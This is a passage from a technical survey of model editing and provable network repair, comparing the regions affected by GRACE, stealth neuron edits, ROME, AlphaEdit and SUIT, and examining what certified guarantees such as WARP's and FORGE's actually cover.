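GRACE needs an if-then rule that ordinary network layers don't contain, so using it means rewriting the model's code. In *Stealth edits to large language models*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) get a similar effect by changing a single neuron in an existing MLP block. The neuron consists of one row of $W_{fc}$ and the matching column of $W$. They replace the row with weights that detect the prompt they want to correct, and the column with a vector that produces the corrected answer.

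The detector works because the block first normalises its input. Apart from a fixed scaling and shift, which can be undone, normalisation puts every vector on the surface of a sphere. Let $x$ be the resulting vector of length 1 at the last token of some prompt, and let $x_*$ be the same vector for the prompt to be corrected. The neuron computes

$$f(x) = \alpha\big(\langle x - x_*,\; x_* - c\rangle + t\big)$$

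where $t$ is a small threshold, $\alpha$ a large multiplier and $c$ a point that the editor can choose. With $c = 0$, and since $\langle x_*, x_*\rangle = 1$, this becomes

$$f(x) = \alpha\big(\langle x, x_*\rangle - (1 - t)\big)$$

So $f$ is positive exactly when the inner product is greater than $1 - t$. The block's nonlinear function then lets large positive numbers through and turns large negative ones into almost zero.

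This condition on the inner product is a condition on distance. For two vectors of length 1,

$$\|x - x_*\|^2 = \langle x, x\rangle - 2\langle x, x_*\rangle + \langle x_*, x_*\rangle = 2 - 2\langle x, x_*\rangle$$

An inner product of at least $1 - t$ means a distance of at most $\sqrt{2t}$. Sutton and colleagues use $t = 0.005$ in their main experiments, so the distance is at most 0.1 and the angle at most about 5.7 degrees. The region is a cap, the part of the sphere that lies inside a ball around $x_*$. A nonzero $c$ also gives a cap, but its centre is no longer $x_*$.

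Sutton and colleagues treat GRACE as a variant of their own method. One difference is that GRACE measures distance before normalisation. In models that normalise only by dividing a vector by its length, doubling the vector doesn't change its position on the sphere. The cap therefore corresponds to an unbounded cone of unnormalised vectors around one direction, whereas GRACE's ball is bounded.

The correction also fades towards the edge of the cap. If $d$ is the distance from $x_*$, the formula above becomes

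$$f(x) = \alpha t\left(1 - \frac{d^2}{2t}\right)$$

With their settings, $\alpha t$ is 50. The response is 50 at the centre of the cap, 37.5 halfway to the edge and 0 at the edge, and the block adds the correcting vector in proportion to the response. A reworded prompt can therefore fall inside the cap and still receive too little of the correction to change the model's answer. For a prompt at right angles to $x_*$, $f$ is −9,950, so the neuron adds nothing.

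This describes GPT-style models, whose MLP blocks have bias terms, constants added to each neuron's input. The Llama and Mamba models lack them, so there is nowhere to put the constant $1 - t$. Sutton and colleagues replace it with a direction $v$ whose inner product with $x$ is almost the same for every prompt. The neuron then responds when

$$\langle x, x_*\rangle > (1 - t)\,\frac{\langle x, v\rangle}{\langle x_*, v\rangle}$$

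If the fraction on the right is 0.99 instead of 1, the effective radius rises from 0.10 to about 0.17. Sutton and colleagues checked how much the inner product varied across 10,000 Wikipedia prompts in one layer of Llama, and treated the variation as negligible.

The region isn't negligible for a proof over activations. Both sides of the inequality are linear in $x$ with no constant term, so it holds on exactly half of the sphere. The region is small only among activations whose inner product with $v$ is close to the usual value, as it seems to be for real prompts. A proof about the whole region would have to cover a hemisphere, unless it also assumed bounds on $\langle x, v\rangle$.

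Their second design, the jet-pack block, avoids this problem. It is a small extra block with its own bias terms and one detector neuron per edit. Before normalising, it subtracts the average activation of general text, so the caps lie around directions measured from that average. This spreads the activations out more, and Sutton and colleagues prove that fewer random prompts fall inside a cap when this kind of spread is greater.

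### Half-spaces and slabs: ROME

ROME has no threshold, so every key vector $k$ receives the change $v_* - Wk_*$ multiplied by the factor $s(k) = (k_*^\top C^{-1} k)/(k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*)$ from the derivation of ROME's update. Since $s$ is linear, the keys that receive at least 80% of the change, those with $s(k) \ge 0.8$, form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to $C^{-1}k_*$. The keys that the edit barely affects, such as those with $|s(k)| \le 0.05$, form a slab between two parallel boundaries. Only the keys with $s(k) = 0$ receive no change, and they form the hyperplane in the middle of the slab.

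Both sets are unbounded. Doubling a key doubles its strength, and moving it any distance parallel to the boundary leaves its strength unchanged. Two keys can therefore receive the same change when they are far apart and quite different changes when they are close together.

In another two-dimensional example, ordinary keys vary much more along the first axis than along the second, with $C = \mathrm{diag}(1, 0.01)$, and $k_* = (1, 0.1)$. Then $C^{-1}k_* = (1, 10)$, the denominator is 2, and a key $(a, b)$ has strength $(a + 10b)/2$.

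| Key | Cosine similarity to $k_*$ | Distance from $k_*$ | Strength $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0.95, 0.05) | 0.999 | 0.07 | 0.725 |
| (0, 0.1) | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.5 |
| (−1, 0.3) | −0.92 | 2.01 | 1 |

The key (0.95, 0.05) points in almost the same direction as $k_*$ but misses more than a quarter of the change. The key (0, 0.1) is nearly at right angles to $k_*$ and receives half the change. The last key points in almost the opposite direction and receives the full change, although a second entry of 0.3 would be rare, since 0.1 is typical.

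These strengths are easier to understand after whitening, which rescales the axes so that ordinary keys vary equally in every direction. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, multiply each key by $C^{-1/2}$ and show that $s(k)$ is the inner product of the two whitened keys, divided by the squared length of the whitened edited key. In the example, the first three keys become (1, 1), (0.95, 0.5) and (0, 1). The third key has the same second entry as the first, while the second key has only half of it, which was hard to see before whitening, when the first key's entry was only 0.1.

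The division makes strength asymmetric. An edit at $k_*$ affects the key (0, 0.1) with strength 0.5, but an edit at (0, 0.1) affects $k_*$ with strength 1. So if an edit about the Eiffel Tower hardly affects the Louvre, we still don't know how an edit about the Louvre would affect the Eiffel Tower.

In real models, ordinary keys mostly have strengths near zero. If $C$ is an average over ordinary keys, the mean of $s(k)^2$ over those keys is $1/(k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*)$, which is 1/2 in the example. GPT-2 XL's keys have 6,400 entries, and for an edit at an ordinary key the denominator $k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*$ averages 6,400. At that value, a typical strength is about 1/80. A fairly thin slab can then contain almost all ordinary keys, but an average can't rule out exceptions.

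Hu and colleagues looked for exceptions among 128 subjects from CounterFact, in every layer of eleven models. The strengths clustered around zero, as expected, but with heavy tails. In the first layer of four of the models, the strength between "Vladimir Mayakovsky" and "Vladimir Bukovsky" was above 0.95, and in GPT-J it was 1.00. An edit there that changed Mayakovsky's native language to French would do the same to Bukovsky's. The strength between "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1" was also 1.00 in GPT-J's first layer.

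Hu and colleagues interpret such pairs as closely related pieces of knowledge. A simpler explanation may be that the two names in each pair end in the same characters. By the first layer, little information from a name's earlier tokens can have reached the key at its last token, so two names with the same last token would have nearly the same key. ROME usually edits a middle layer, where this should matter less.

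### Subspaces: AlphaEdit's projection

If the keys that an edit must not affect all lay in the sheet where $s(k) = 0$, the edit would leave their outputs exactly unchanged. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, try to arrange this. Let the columns of $K_0$ be the keys to preserve, which they estimate from 100,000 facts taken from Wikipedia. They look for a projection matrix $P$ with $PK_0 = 0$ and replace the weight change $\Delta$ by $\Delta P$. Then

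$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0 + \Delta(PK_0) = WK_0$$

The outputs for the preserved keys stay the same whatever $\Delta$ is. By linearity, the outputs for every weighted sum of these keys also stay the same, so the preserved region is the subspace of all such sums.

To find $P$, they use the smaller matrix $K_0K_0^\top$. If $K_0K_0^\top x = 0$, then $\|K_0^\top x\|^2 = x^\top K_0K_0^\top x = 0$, so $x$ is perpendicular to every preserved key. These vectors make up the null space. The eigenvectors of $K_0K_0^\top$ with eigenvalue zero span this space, and $P$ projects onto it.

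There may be no eigenvectors with an eigenvalue of exactly zero. A hundred thousand varied keys with 6,400 entries each will usually span all 6,400 dimensions. The preserved subspace is then the whole space, $P$ is zero, and no edit is possible. Fang and colleagues note that eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero in practice, so they count every direction with an eigenvalue of at most $10^{-2}$ as null. This makes editing possible, but $PK_0$ is no longer zero, so the proof above no longer applies exactly to the keys that the edit should preserve.

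The two-dimensional example shows how much this can matter. The second axis has eigenvalue 0.01, so it just counts as null, and $P$ keeps only a key's second entry. If we scale the projected update so that it still sends $k_*$ to $v_*$, its strength at $(a, b)$ is

$$s_P = \frac{k_*^\top P k}{k_*^\top P k_*} = 10b$$

The key (1, 0) now receives none of the change, whereas ROME gives it half. But an ordinary key typically has a second entry of about 0.1 or −0.1, so it receives the full change or its opposite. The mean squared strength over ordinary keys is 1, twice ROME's.

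The projected update's average squared change in output over ordinary keys could not have been lower than ROME's, since ROME minimises that average among updates that send $k_*$ to $v_*$. The projection changes the outputs for some keys less than ROME does, but only by changing others more. Liu and colleagues describe the two constraints as equivalent. Both favour directions in which ordinary keys vary little, but $C^{-1}$ gives a direction more weight the less the keys vary along it, while $P$ gives these directions a weight of 1 and all others a weight of 0.

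AlphaEdit doesn't in fact hit $v_*$ exactly, because it also penalises large weight changes. For a single first edit, its formula reduces to

$$\Delta = \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,k_*^\top P}{1 + q}, \qquad q = k_*^\top P k_*$$

so the edited key itself receives a fraction $q/(1+q)$ of the change. If most of $k_*$ lies in the preserved subspace, $q$ is small and the edit is weak. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) identifies the same limitation: the projection can make an edit less effective when its key has a large component in directions that ordinary keys occupy.

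Small changes to outputs that should be preserved can add up over many edits. *BetaEdit* (2026) measures how much the outputs for preserved keys change as AlphaEdit makes successive edits to LLaMA3-8B. The change grew with the number of edits and was often larger than with MEMIT, which uses no projection. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) notes that the projector comes from a finite sample of keys. Even an exact null space of that sample would not protect a key outside the sample's span.

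AlphaEdit still preserves more than MEMIT in tests on neighbouring subjects. Fang and colleagues found that after 2,000 edits to LLaMA3-8B, the model preferred the correct answer on 67.9% of CounterFact's neighbour prompts with AlphaEdit, against 51.6% with MEMIT. The penalty on large changes may account for some of this difference, and *FisherEdit* (2026) examines that possibility by varying the projection, penalty and threshold separately. But the unedited model scored 89.5%, and the 22-point drop with AlphaEdit shows that its proof does not cover all of these prompts.

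Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, obtained nearly the same result, 69.0%. They continued to 10,000 edits and found that performance was stable up to 3,000 but had degraded after about 5,000. They call the guarantee local to the sample of keys used to compute $P$.

### Removing what subjects share: SUIT

Keys for different subjects have a lot in common, such as whatever marks the end of a proper noun. If this common part remains in $k_*$, an edit about the Eiffel Tower also acts on the Louvre's key, which contains it too. *SUIT* (Park, Kim and Jo, 2025) removes the common part before computing the update.

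They collect the keys of 10,000 subjects and use a singular value decomposition to find the directions that account for most of the keys' total squared length. They take just enough of these directions to reach a set proportion of the total, 40% for LLaMA3 and 60% for GPT-J and Qwen2.5. If the columns of $U$ are these directions, the new key is

$$k' = k_* - UU^\top k_*$$

The model will still compute $k_*$ when someone mentions the Eiffel Tower, so the edit has to work on $k_*$ as well as $k'$. It does, because $k'$ is perpendicular to the part that was removed. In the simplest case, an update acts on a key $k$ with strength $k'^\top k/\|k'\|^2$. This strength is 1 for $k_*$, because $k_*$ has the same inner product with $k'$ as $k'$ itself, and 0 for a key made up only of shared directions. SUIT then puts $k'$ into AlphaEdit's formula, where $P$ changes these strengths slightly.

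Park and colleagues measured how much of an edit still acts through the shared directions. They applied the weight change to only the shared part of each key, then divided the squared length of the result by the squared length of the result for the whole key.

| Prompts | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited statement | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.004 |
| Paraphrases | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.004 |
| Neighbouring subjects | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.02 |

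These ratios are not strictly shares, since the outputs from the two parts of a key can partly cancel. Still, the gap is large, and AlphaEdit's high ratio for neighbours suggests that many of its side effects come from what subjects have in common. After 1,000 edits to LLaMA3, the model still generated its original answer on 74.2% of neighbour prompts with SUIT and 31.0% with AlphaEdit. Success on paraphrases was about 90% for both. The restriction on the key accounts for only part of the improvement. SUIT also restricts the change in the value to two directions, and either restriction alone gave a higher overall score than AlphaEdit.

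The removed part contains some of what distinguishes one subject from another, as well as what subjects have in common. Its variance across 5,000 CounterFact subjects was 2.0, compared with 5.3 for the part that SUIT keeps. When Park and colleagues removed more, the edit disturbed neighbouring subjects less, but beyond a certain point it began to fail.

### The region named and the region affected

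The person stating a guarantee chooses the region $R$. The edit's footprint, the set of activations for which the edited layer's output differs from the original layer's, need not match $R$.

| Method | Region a guarantee might name | Footprint of the edit |
|---|---|---|
| GRACE | Ball around a stored key | The same ball, minus points nearer to another key |
| Detector neuron in an existing block | Cap around one prompt's activation | The cap, plus wherever the overwritten neuron was active |
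| ROME | Ball around $k_*$ | Every key except those with $s(k) = 0$ |
| AlphaEdit | Span of the preserved keys | Every key with a component along $Pk_*$ |

For the detector neuron, the mismatch arises because it replaces an existing neuron. Outside the cap the new neuron adds almost nothing, but any contribution the old neuron made there is lost. Sutton and colleagues replace the row with the smallest weights to limit the damage, but they still attribute most of the loss in prediction quality after edits in later layers to the missing neuron. The jet-pack block overwrites nothing, so it avoids this problem.

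A ball suits ROME poorly, even close to $k_*$. In the two-dimensional example, a ball of radius 0.1 contains keys with strengths from about 0.5 to 1.5. Keeping every strength between 0.9 and 1.1 requires reducing the radius to 0.02. An ellipse that follows the shape of $C$ keeps the strengths within the same limits and extends 0.14 along the first axis and 0.014 along the second. The edit also acts outside both regions, so the key (0, 0.1) receives half the change even though a guarantee over the ball or the ellipse doesn't cover it.

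The natural choice for $R_{\text{keep}}$, the region where ROME should leave the output unchanged, is the slab $|s(k)| \le \varepsilon$. Inside it, the layer's output moves by at most $\varepsilon\|v_* - Wk_*\|$. The slab includes keys of any length, most of which no text could produce, but it excludes any unrelated subject whose whitened key points towards the edited one.

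## What can be proved over a region, and where the proof stops

A region contains infinitely many activations, so nobody can check them one at a time. But the edited matrix is a linear map, and simple formulas give the worst value of a linear function over a ball or a box, so proofs about the edited layer's output are short and exact. Proofs about later outputs get harder with each nonlinear step. In a generative model, they must also account for the downstream network's other inputs, which a region at one layer and one token does not constrain.

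### Worst cases over balls and boxes

Take a function $w \cdot x + b$ of an activation $x$, with $w$ and $b$ fixed. It could be the strength $s(k)$ with which a ROME edit acts on a key, or the difference between the scores of two words. Every point in the ball of radius $r$ around $x_0$ has the form $x_0 + \delta$ with $\|\delta\| \le r$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$w \cdot (x_0 + \delta) + b \;\ge\; w \cdot x_0 + b - r\|w\|$$

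The choice $\delta = -r\,w/\|w\|$ reaches this bound, so it is the exact minimum. In a box, each entry $x_i$ varies independently between limits $l_i$ and $u_i$, so we can minimise one entry at a time:

$$\min_{x \in \text{box}} (w \cdot x + b) = b + \sum_i \min(w_i l_i,\, w_i u_i)$$

Both calculations take only a few operations per entry, so the 6,400 entries of a GPT-2 XL key are no obstacle.

Consider again the two-dimensional edit with $k_* = (1, 0.1)$ and $C^{-1}k_* = (1, 10)$. Its strength is $s(k) = w \cdot k$ with $w = (0.5, 5)$, and $\|w\|$ is about 5.02. The key (0.95, 0.05), which receives a strength of 0.725, lies 0.0707 from $k_*$. Over the ball that just reaches this key, the lowest strength is

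$$1 - 0.0707 \times 5.02 \approx 0.645$$

and it occurs at about (0.993, 0.030). Someone who tested only the known key would have overestimated what the edit guarantees at that distance.

A box with half-width 0.05 also just reaches the key (0.95, 0.05), at one of its corners. The lowest strength over the box is $1 - 0.05 \times (0.5 + 5) = 0.725$, so here the known key is the worst point. Boxes become less useful in many dimensions. With 6,400 entries, the corners of a box are 80 times as far from its centre as the middles of its sides, so the strength can fall up to 80 times as far over the box as over a ball whose radius equals the box's half-width.

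By the ball formula, the strength is guaranteed to be at least 0.8 if the radius is at most $0.2/\|w\|$, which is about 0.04 in the example. In ROME, $w \cdot k_* = 1$, so $\|w\|$ is at least $1/\|k_*\|$ and this radius can never exceed 20% of the length of $k_*$. The radius in the example is well below that limit because multiplying by $C^{-1}$ turns $w$ away from $k_*$. A ball in whitened units, which is an ellipsoid in the original units, reaches the full 20%.

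We can bound the output vector in the same way. ROME sets $\hat W k_* = v_*$, so for any key in the ball around $k_*$,

$$\|\hat W k - v_*\| = \|\hat W (k - k_*)\| \le r\|\hat W\|$$

where $\|\hat W\|$ is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix stretches any vector. For a region that the edit should leave alone, write $\Delta W$ for the weight change and $k_0$ for the centre of the ball. The triangle inequality gives

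$$\|\Delta W k\| \le \|\Delta W k_0\| + \|\Delta W (k - k_0)\| \le \|\Delta W k_0\| + r\|\Delta W\|$$

For a rank-one edit, this bound is exact. In the example, the key $(1, -0.1)$ has strength zero, so the edit leaves its output unchanged. But a ball of radius 0.04 around it contains keys with strengths from $-0.2$ to $0.2$. If this were the Louvre's key, a slightly different mention of the Louvre could receive a fifth of the change intended for the Eiffel Tower.

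For edits of higher rank the bound can be loose, because $\Delta W$ may map the direction it stretches most to an output that doesn't line up with $\Delta W k_0$. If $\Delta W$ is diagonal with entries 1 and 3, $k_0 = (1, 0)$ and $r = 1$, the bound is 4 but the largest change is about 3.2. The bound is still valid, but someone who relied on it would choose a smaller region than necessary.

### Polytopes and their vertices

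These formulas stop working once a nonlinear function follows the edited layer. Sotoudeh and Thakur handle nonlinear functions made of linear pieces, such as ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A network built from ReLUs divides its inputs into polytopes, called linear regions, and computes a linear function on each.

A weight in such a network affects both the linear functions and the boundaries between the regions. In a one-input example from Sotoudeh and Thakur, changing one weight from 1 to 2 changes the slope of the output on one piece and also moves the boundary of that piece from 1 to 0.5. This double effect quickly makes searching directly for suitable weights infeasible.

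The method separates the two effects by keeping two copies of the network. One copy keeps the original weights and determines which neurons are active. The other computes the output, and the repair changes only this copy. The boundaries therefore stay fixed, and the output depends linearly on the weights of any single repaired layer. The smallest repair is the solution of a linear program, which minimises a linear quantity subject to linear inequalities. Standard software solves such problems in polynomial time.

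Because the boundaries are fixed, infinitely many requirements reduce to a finite number. The network is linear on each polytope, so if the outputs at the vertices satisfy a set of linear inequalities, the outputs everywhere else in the polytope do too. In Sotoudeh and Thakur's one-input example, the outputs must lie between −0.8 and −0.4. Two linear pieces meet at 1, so checking the inputs 0.5, 1 and 1.5 is enough. The smallest repair changes one weight by 0.2, which moves the outputs at those inputs from −0.5, −1 and −1 to −0.4, −0.8 and −0.7.

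The method can handle many lines at once. Sotoudeh and Thakur reduced 100 lines between clear digits and their foggy copies to 16,024 points. Repairing the last layer of a small network took 18 seconds, and the repaired network provably classifies every image on every line correctly. On 10,000 other foggy images, which the proof does not cover, accuracy rose from 19.5% to 65.5%.

Higher dimensions are a harder obstacle. Sotoudeh and Thakur could not compute the linear regions of a whole five-dimensional polytope for an aircraft collision-avoidance network with five inputs, because existing methods handle only one or two dimensions for networks of that size. They instead repaired ten two-dimensional slices through the polytope. The repaired network gave the right advice at all but 290 of 5,466 faulty points found on other slices.

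Listing the vertices is impossible at a transformer's width. A box in $d$ dimensions has $2^d$ vertices, and for a box of GPT-2 XL keys that number is 1,927 digits long. For a linear function, taking the minimum entry by entry finds the worst vertex without listing the others. But if the functions downstream are piecewise linear, each linear region inside the box has its own vertices to check. GPT-2's GELU activation is curved, as are the attention weights and normalisation in transformers generally, so the exact reduction to vertices doesn't apply to GPT-2.

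The smallest polytope containing the keys of twenty rewordings has at most twenty vertices. If a ROME edit has a strength of at least 0.8 at each of these keys, it has at least that strength throughout the polytope. But the polytope has at most 19 dimensions, while the space has 6,400, so the key of a twenty-first rewording will almost certainly lie outside it.

There is also a way to prove a bound over a polytope without knowing its vertices. Suppose the region consists of all $x$ with $a_i \cdot x \le b_i$ for a list of inequalities. If we can find numbers $p_i \ge 0$ with $\sum_i p_i a_i = w$, then for every $x$ in the region

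$$w \cdot x = \sum_i p_i\,(a_i \cdot x) \le \sum_i p_i b_i$$

Linear programming duality guarantees that the best choice of $p_i$ gives the exact maximum. The proof then needs one number per inequality, and a box in 6,400 dimensions has only 12,800 inequalities. *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (Fu and Li, 2021) uses this to repair whole linear regions of ReLU networks. In a comparison on 87 faulty regions of another collision-avoidance network, its method took 2.5 seconds, while listing the vertices for Sotoudeh and Thakur's method took 25 seconds, even with only three input dimensions.

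Fu and Li leave the original weights alone and add a small patch network. Its output corrects the faulty region and falls to zero within a distance outside it that they can make as small as they like. In a large network, they start the patch from a hidden layer, so the region is a set of activations. The patch still has no effect on activations far from the region, but Fu and Li acknowledge that the same guarantee no longer holds for inputs. Two images that look quite different can have activations close enough for the patch to affect both. When they added a patch at the 17th hidden layer of AlexNet, an image classifier, the network classified all 50 images in the repair set correctly, but its accuracy on ordinary images fell from 83.1% to 81.3%.

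### Certified radii in a text classifier

Later repair methods were applied to transformers, but according to Hsu and colleagues' *WARP* (April 2026), the provable ones changed only the final classification layer. In a classifier with two labels, that layer has only two rows of weights, which makes it hard to satisfy every requirement as the list of texts to repair grows. WARP repairs the dense layer just before the classification layer, a 768 by 768 matrix in both models that Hsu and colleagues tested.

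The models were BERT and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. One task, SST-2, is to decide whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. The other, RTE, is to decide whether one passage implies another. The texts to repair came from a collection of adversarial examples, which are texts with small rewordings or misspellings designed to make a classifier fail.

Let $v$ be the activation that enters the repaired layer. The classifier computes its scores as $W_c\,\sigma(Wv + b) + b_c$, where only $W$ changes during the repair. The gap is the score of the correct label minus the highest other score, so a positive gap means a correct answer. The nonlinear function $\sigma$ makes the gap nonlinear in $W$. WARP replaces it with a linear approximation around the current weights and solves a quadratic program, which minimises a squared quantity subject to linear inequalities:

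$$\min_{B,\,\xi}\ \tfrac{\rho}{2}\|B\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i \xi_i$$

subject to

$$g_i + \langle a_i, B\rangle + \xi_i \ge 1, \qquad g_p + \langle a_p, B\rangle \ge 0.3, \qquad \xi_i \ge 0$$

The index $i$ runs over the texts to repair and $p$ over the texts to protect. Each $g$ is a current gap, and each $\langle a, B\rangle$ is the predicted change in it. The weight change is $UB$, and the two columns of $U$ are the main output directions of the current matrix. The slack variables $\xi_i$ let a repair fall short temporarily, with a penalty. WARP applies the solution, makes a new approximation and repeats until the true gap of every text to repair is at least 1. In the main tests, this took four to six rounds.

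Hsu and colleagues derive three guarantees from this procedure. Every repaired text has a gap of at least 1, every protected text keeps a gap of at least 0.3, and the label stays the same throughout a ball around each repaired activation. Their abstract makes all three conditional on the linear approximation, but only the guarantee for protected texts depends on it. WARP checks the true gaps of the repaired texts before it stops, so for those texts the approximation affects only whether WARP finds a repair that passes. For the protected texts, a constraint that holds for the approximation can fail for the true network. On SST-2, 798 of 800 protected texts kept the required gap in DistilBERT and 786 of 800 in BERT. The others fell slightly short but kept their labels. On RTE, all 200 kept the required gap in both models.

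The radius of the ball comes from a Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how fast a function can change. The repaired layer stretches a vector by at most $\|\tilde W\|$, where $\tilde W$ is the repaired matrix. The activation functions in these models never increase a distance, and the classification layer stretches a vector by at most $\|W_c\|$. With $L = \|\tilde W\|\,\|W_c\|$, WARP certifies the radius

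$$\varepsilon^* = \frac{\text{gap}}{2L}$$

This is the ball formula with $L$ in place of $\|w\|$ and the radius halved. A proof of this kind needs the extra factor because the difference between two scores can change at a rate of up to $\sqrt2\,\|W_c\|$. The radius $\text{gap}/L$ is therefore not safe in general, but $\text{gap}/(2L)$ is.

| Model and task | Repaired texts now correct | General accuracy, before and after | Accuracy on new attacks, before and after | Median certified radius |
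|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, SST-2 | 108 of 108 | 98.2%, 91.4% | 22.3%, 69.0% | 0.211 |
| BERT, SST-2 | 105 of 105 | 98.5%, 92.7% | 23.2%, 64.7% | 0.016 |
| DistilBERT, RTE | 47 of 47 | 99.2%, 83.8% | 37.4%, 44.1% | 0.305 |
| BERT, RTE | 50 of 50 | 99.0%, 86.2% | 39.3%, 47.9% | 0.028 |

General accuracy is the share of ordinary texts, outside the protected set, that the model classifies correctly. Before the repair, Hsu and colleagues briefly fine-tuned the layer and the classification head to make the quadratic program easier to solve, then chose 2,000 ordinary texts that the tuned model classified correctly. DistilBERT's 91.4% therefore means that the repair caused the model to misclassify about 170 of these texts, while all 800 protected texts kept their labels. Fine-tuning every layer also fixed every text that needed repair and reduced general accuracy by a similar amount, but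 it did worse than WARP on new attacks. A low-rank update trained by gradient descent kept general accuracy at 97% or more but failed to fix 8% to 55% of the texts that needed repair.

Changing some answers trades off against preserving others. With no protected texts, DistilBERT's median radius on SST-2 was 1.057, but its general accuracy fell to 0.8%. Protecting 2,400 texts raised general accuracy to 95.8% but reduced the median radius to 0.138.

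### How much room the certified balls leave

Hsu and colleagues tested how conservative the certified radii are by adding random vectors to each repaired activation. They drew 1,000 vectors from larger and larger balls and recorded when the label first changed. No label changed within a certified radius. They report that labels first change at 25 to 400 times the radius, but these figures are medians for the different models. For DistilBERT on SST-2, 37 of 108 labels had changed by 20 times the radius, and all had by 40 times. The medians for BERT were 400 on SST-2 and 250 on RTE.

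They conclude that the repaired texts are much more robust than the certificates guarantee. For DistilBERT, the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. In 768 dimensions, a random vector typically has only about 1/28 of its length along any given direction, and even the best of 1,000 draws has only about 12%. If the gap were exactly linear with slope $L$, the Lipschitz bound would be tight, but random tests would still first change the label at about 17 times the certified radius. This is partly because of the factor of 2 in the formula and partly because random vectors rarely point close to the worst direction. DistilBERT's median of 25 is not far above 17, so its worst perturbation may lie fairly close to the certified ball.

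BERT's medians are too large for this explanation, so its Lipschitz bound is probably loose. Hsu and colleagues attribute BERT's small radii to the larger weight change it needed. But the repair can't be the whole reason, because the spectral norm of BERT's layer was already 13.4 before any repair, compared with 1.5 for DistilBERT.

The balls contain few, if any, of the new adversarial texts measured in an appendix to *WARP*. For DistilBERT on SST-2, only five of 1,207 new texts lie within 20 times the certified radius of the nearest repaired activation, and the median distance is 37 times the radius. The appendix doesn't report whether any of those five is inside a ball, so the balls cover at most 0.4% of the new texts. For BERT, all the new texts lie more than 150 times the radius away on SST-2 and more than 90 times on RTE, so the balls cover none of them.

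The repair still helped many of these distant texts. DistilBERT correctly classified all five of the nearest texts, 82% of those at 25 to 30 times the radius, and 47% of those beyond 50 times the radius. A text's closeness to a repaired activation is therefore useful evidence that the repair will work on that text. But this evidence comes from testing, since almost none of the texts lie where the proof applies.

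### Why one activation does not fix a generative model's output

Within its ball, WARP's certificate covers the classifier's final answer, because the classifier condenses the whole text into one vector before the repaired layer and uses no other input after that. A generative model edited in a middle layer has no such bottleneck, because attention in the later layers also uses the vectors at other tokens. Those vectors are part of $c$, the other inputs to the downstream network.

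The prompts "The Eiffel Tower is a landmark. The capital of France is" and "The Eiffel Tower is in" produce the same key at "Tower". After an edit that moves the tower to Rome, the model should still answer Paris to the first prompt but answer Rome to the second. Suppose a guarantee required the score for Rome to exceed the score for Paris for every key in a region and every possible $c$. If the region contains this key, the guarantee is false for any edited model that still answers the first prompt correctly, so no proof technique can establish it.

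The injectivity theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues shows that the hidden state at a prompt's last token almost surely determines the whole prompt, and with it $c$ and the model's next word. But the state at "Tower" determines only the text up to "Tower", which leaves the question open. Even at the last token, a ball consists almost entirely of points that no prompt produces, and those points have no corresponding $c$. The theorem also doesn't limit how much $c$ can differ between two prompts whose states are close.

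The proof can end at the edited layer's output. The bound $\|\hat W k - v_*\| \le r\|\hat W\|$ holds for every prompt whose key lies in the ball, whatever the rest of the prompt contains. But it only limits the output vector's distance from $v_*$ and does not guarantee that the model outputs "Rome". ROME selects $v_*$ by testing it with particular prompts, and whether a nearby vector also leads to "Rome" depends on the downstream network and on $c$.

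Another option is to fix $c$ at its values for one prompt and let only the key vary. The proof can then concern the answer, but only for that prompt with an altered key. Every other prompt has its own $c$ and needs its own proof. At the edited token, the model computes the key from a vector that it then adds to the MLP block's output, so a real change in the key comes with a change in that vector. With $c$ fixed, the proof therefore covers combinations of key and context that no text produces and misses those that rewordings produce.

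The proof could instead let $c$ vary within its own region, covering the vectors at all the other tokens. That would be closest to a claim about a set of prompts, but the bounds would have to pass through every remaining layer, about thirty for an edit at layer 18 of GPT-2 XL. If each layer's bound were loose by a factor of only 2, the combined bound would be loose by a factor of about a billion. WARP's bounds were already loose for BERT after two matrices and one nonlinear function. Attention makes this harder because it multiplies activations together, so its sensitivity to one vector depends on the size of the others.

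Editing the last matrix of a generative model avoids all this, since the final activation already reflects the whole prompt. Hsu and colleagues took this route in *FORGE*, and the ball formula extends their margin of 0.1 at one activation to a region at no cost. The safe word still outscores the toxic one for every final activation within

$$r = \frac{0.1}{\|w_{\text{safe}} - w_{\text{toxic}}\|}$$

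of the repaired one, where the denominator comes from the two words' rows in the edited matrix. With several toxic words, the smallest of these radii applies.

Even this larger guarantee covers only one word of output. Once the model writes that word, the text is longer and the next activation lies somewhere else. FORGE therefore generates the whole continuation again after each edit, and cancels the edit if a toxicity classifier's score has risen by more than 0.02. In the GPT-2 experiment, FORGE proposed 17 edits and cancelled one, which satisfied all its proven inequalities but still made the continuation more toxic. The check applies to only one continuation of one prompt, and it lets small increases add up. Over the fifteen repairs FORGE allows per prompt, the score could rise by 0.3 without violating the guarantee, although the threshold for calling a text toxic is 0.1.

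FORGE's other editing method uses AlphaEdit's projection to change MLP layers in the middle of the model. It has no certificate for individual words, because too much of the network comes after those layers, but it reduced measured gender bias more than the certified method did in three of the five models. In GPT-2, bias fell by 94% with the projection and by 72% with the certified method, on 1,886 prompts that neither method had used for repair and that the certificate doesn't cover. The projection also did less damage to the model's predictions of ordinary text.

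## Intended prompts that fall outside the region

The balls that WARP certified contained almost none of the new texts that the repair went on to fix. Coverage, the share of intended prompts whose activation lies inside the region, puts a number on this problem:

$$\mathrm{cov}(R) = \Pr_{p \sim Q}\big[E(p) \in R\big]$$

Here $E(p)$ is the activation that prompt $p$ produces, and $Q$ is a probability distribution over intended prompts. In practice, $Q$ is a list of test prompts, and evaluators count how many produce activations inside the region.

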